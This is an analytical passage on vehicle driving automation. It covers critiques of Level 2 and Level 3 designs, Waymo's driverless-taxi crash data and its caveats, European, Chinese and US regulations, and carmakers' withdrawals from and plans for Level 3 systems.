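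In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) criticize Level 2 in particular. They compare it to an assignment for two people in which only one has the instructions. The other may have to finish the work at any moment, without notice, and will take all the blame if it goes wrong. They ask at what point it would be easier to do the whole assignment alone. This is close to the duplication argument, but they blame the way engineers divide the work. In their view, designers automate whatever they can and assume that a person can manage the remaining tasks, whether or not those tasks make sense together.

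Canellas and Haga's conclusion is partly legal. A designer may be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between a type of accident and a precaution the designer left out. Canellas and Haga say nearly 70 years of research had established such a link before the first fatal Tesla crashes, so manufacturers can't simply blame inattentive drivers.

This reasoning implies that Level 2 can be fixed, because a designer can be at fault for leaving out a precaution only if that precaution was available. It also doesn't depend on whether Level 2 is harmful overall. A manufacturer could be responsible for a death that a better camera would have prevented, even if its cars crashed less often than others. Canellas and Haga cite six fatal accidents with automated cars but give no mileage, so we can't tell from their article whether the cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones.

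Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, objects to hands-free driving. In WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026), she says that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too. That is plausible, but making them hold the wheel isn't enough to solve the problem. On Volvo's track, drivers who had to hold the wheel hit the obstacle about as often as those who didn't have to.

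Bryant Walker Smith criticizes Level 3 automation, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's summary of a February 2026 Reuters analysis. He says that a Level 3 car that reaches its limits must keep driving itself for at least six seconds, and probably much longer, and he suggests that it may make more sense to go straight to Level 4. This is the same reasoning as in the 2013 essay on supervised driving, and it amounts to a claim that Level 3 is inferior.

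### Whether Level 4 is an achievable alternative

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the best evidence that a safer alternative exists. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that the taxis were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The taxis ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often.

The comparison depends on the researchers' judgement. People report only about half of their crashes, while companies had to report even minor scrapes involving automated cars. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that only 22% would have been reported. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's incidents, the reduction would have been 36% instead of 68%.

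Results also varied between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The comparison was with ordinary drivers, some of them drunk or tired, in cars of all ages. Waymo's advantage would be smaller against alert drivers in new cars with emergency braking.

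Level 4 driverless taxis are available in Phoenix, but not to someone in a small town who needs a car for work, and nobody can yet buy a Level 4 car for private use in the United States. For most buyers, the realistic alternative to partial automation is driving by hand with emergency braking. Cicchino compared Level 2 with that alternative and found no convincing difference. Waymo's figures are therefore much more useful for deciding what manufacturers should develop next than for deciding what a commuter should do today.

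### Rules for partial automation

Regulators in Europe and China permit partial automation under certain conditions, so they also treat its problems as fixable. Their rules show which risks they expect the design to control.

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which it calls Driver Control Assistance Systems. According to S&P Global, it allows hands-free motorway driving and lets the car start a lane change by itself, provided the car constantly monitors the driver. Because the driver remains responsible, manufacturers can introduce an approved system widely. Level 3 systems fall under UN Regulation 157, and each country must write its rules into national law before anyone can use these systems there. Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic are among the few that have done so.

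This makes Level 2, the design that depends more on human attention, easier to sell. The law is understandable, because the driver's legal position doesn't change at Level 2. But the driver also has to notice failures without a warning from the car, which people find much harder than responding to a takeover request.

On 4 August 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4 that is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes the standard's main requirements. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive driver and have a defined strategy for reaching minimal risk. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over. Manufacturers must tell buyers clearly what the system can't do and when the driver's role changes. Inspectors will check each manufacturer's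 safety procedures and records, and independent laboratories will test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

Driving as well as a competent, attentive driver is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or on their phones. A car that meets this standard will be safer than most drivers until it requests a takeover. After that, the standard offers less assurance because the outcome depends on how the particular driver responds. Driver monitoring reduces this risk, but it can't show whether the driver has noticed a lorry in the next lane.

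The United States has no comparable requirements for Level 2. Federal rules never formally banned hands-free driving, and the NTSB complains about the lack of federal guidance on how manufacturers should implement partial automation. A recent federal standard for automatic emergency braking addresses situations like those at San Antonio and Philadelphia. As more cars meet it, fewer lives should depend on whether a Level 2 driver spots a stopped vehicle, though drivers of ordinary cars will benefit too.

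### Who is leaving Level 3, and who is joining

Three manufacturers have withdrawn from Level 3 or are doing so. S&P Global and Ta Nea report the reasons they gave.

| Company | What it did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Suspended Drive Pilot for new models | Limited demand |
| BMW | Is dropping Personal Pilot from the updated 7 Series in 2026 | Too little demand to make it profitable |
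| Stellantis | Shelved AutoDrive in 2025 | High cost, difficulty of validation and limited consumer interest |

None of them cited safety as a reason for the withdrawals. S&P Global's analysts also point to liability, because the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving. Buyers in Germany paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that worked on few roads and often switched itself off. The withdrawals therefore aren't evidence that drivers can't handle takeover requests.

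The commercial reasons are related to safety, though. The systems were expensive because they needed extra sensors and extensive testing, and their narrow domains kept them out of conditions in which they might fail. A manufacturer could have offered Level 3 on more roads for less money by accepting more risk, but it would then have been liable for the crashes. These companies found that Level 3 was hard to sell at the level of safety they were willing to guarantee.

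Other companies still plan to sell Level 3 automation. According to Ta Nea, Ford intends to offer it from 2028 as an option on affordable electric cars, including a pickup at about $30,000. GM plans to introduce it in the Cadillac Escalade IQ by 2028, on 600,000 miles of mapped roads. Honda was aiming for mass production after 2027. Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric vehicles, argued that the company could start saving customers time immediately and at a low price.

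That argument about convenience is fair if the car is at least as safe as the driver it replaces. John Krafcik, who used to run Waymo, disagrees. He said that manufacturers and customers who have tried Level 3 find it isn't worth the trouble. McKinsey estimated that developing a Level 3 system costs up to $1.5 billion, almost twice as much as a Level 2 system. Chinese regulators have approved Level 3 cars from Changan and BAIC.

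BMW and Mercedes-Benz are focusing on advanced Level 2 systems. BMW's new system drives hands-free on motorways at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms the move with a look. It costs a fraction of what Personal Pilot did. Customers get automation that works on more roads and at higher speeds, but they have to watch it the whole time and are responsible for anything they miss.
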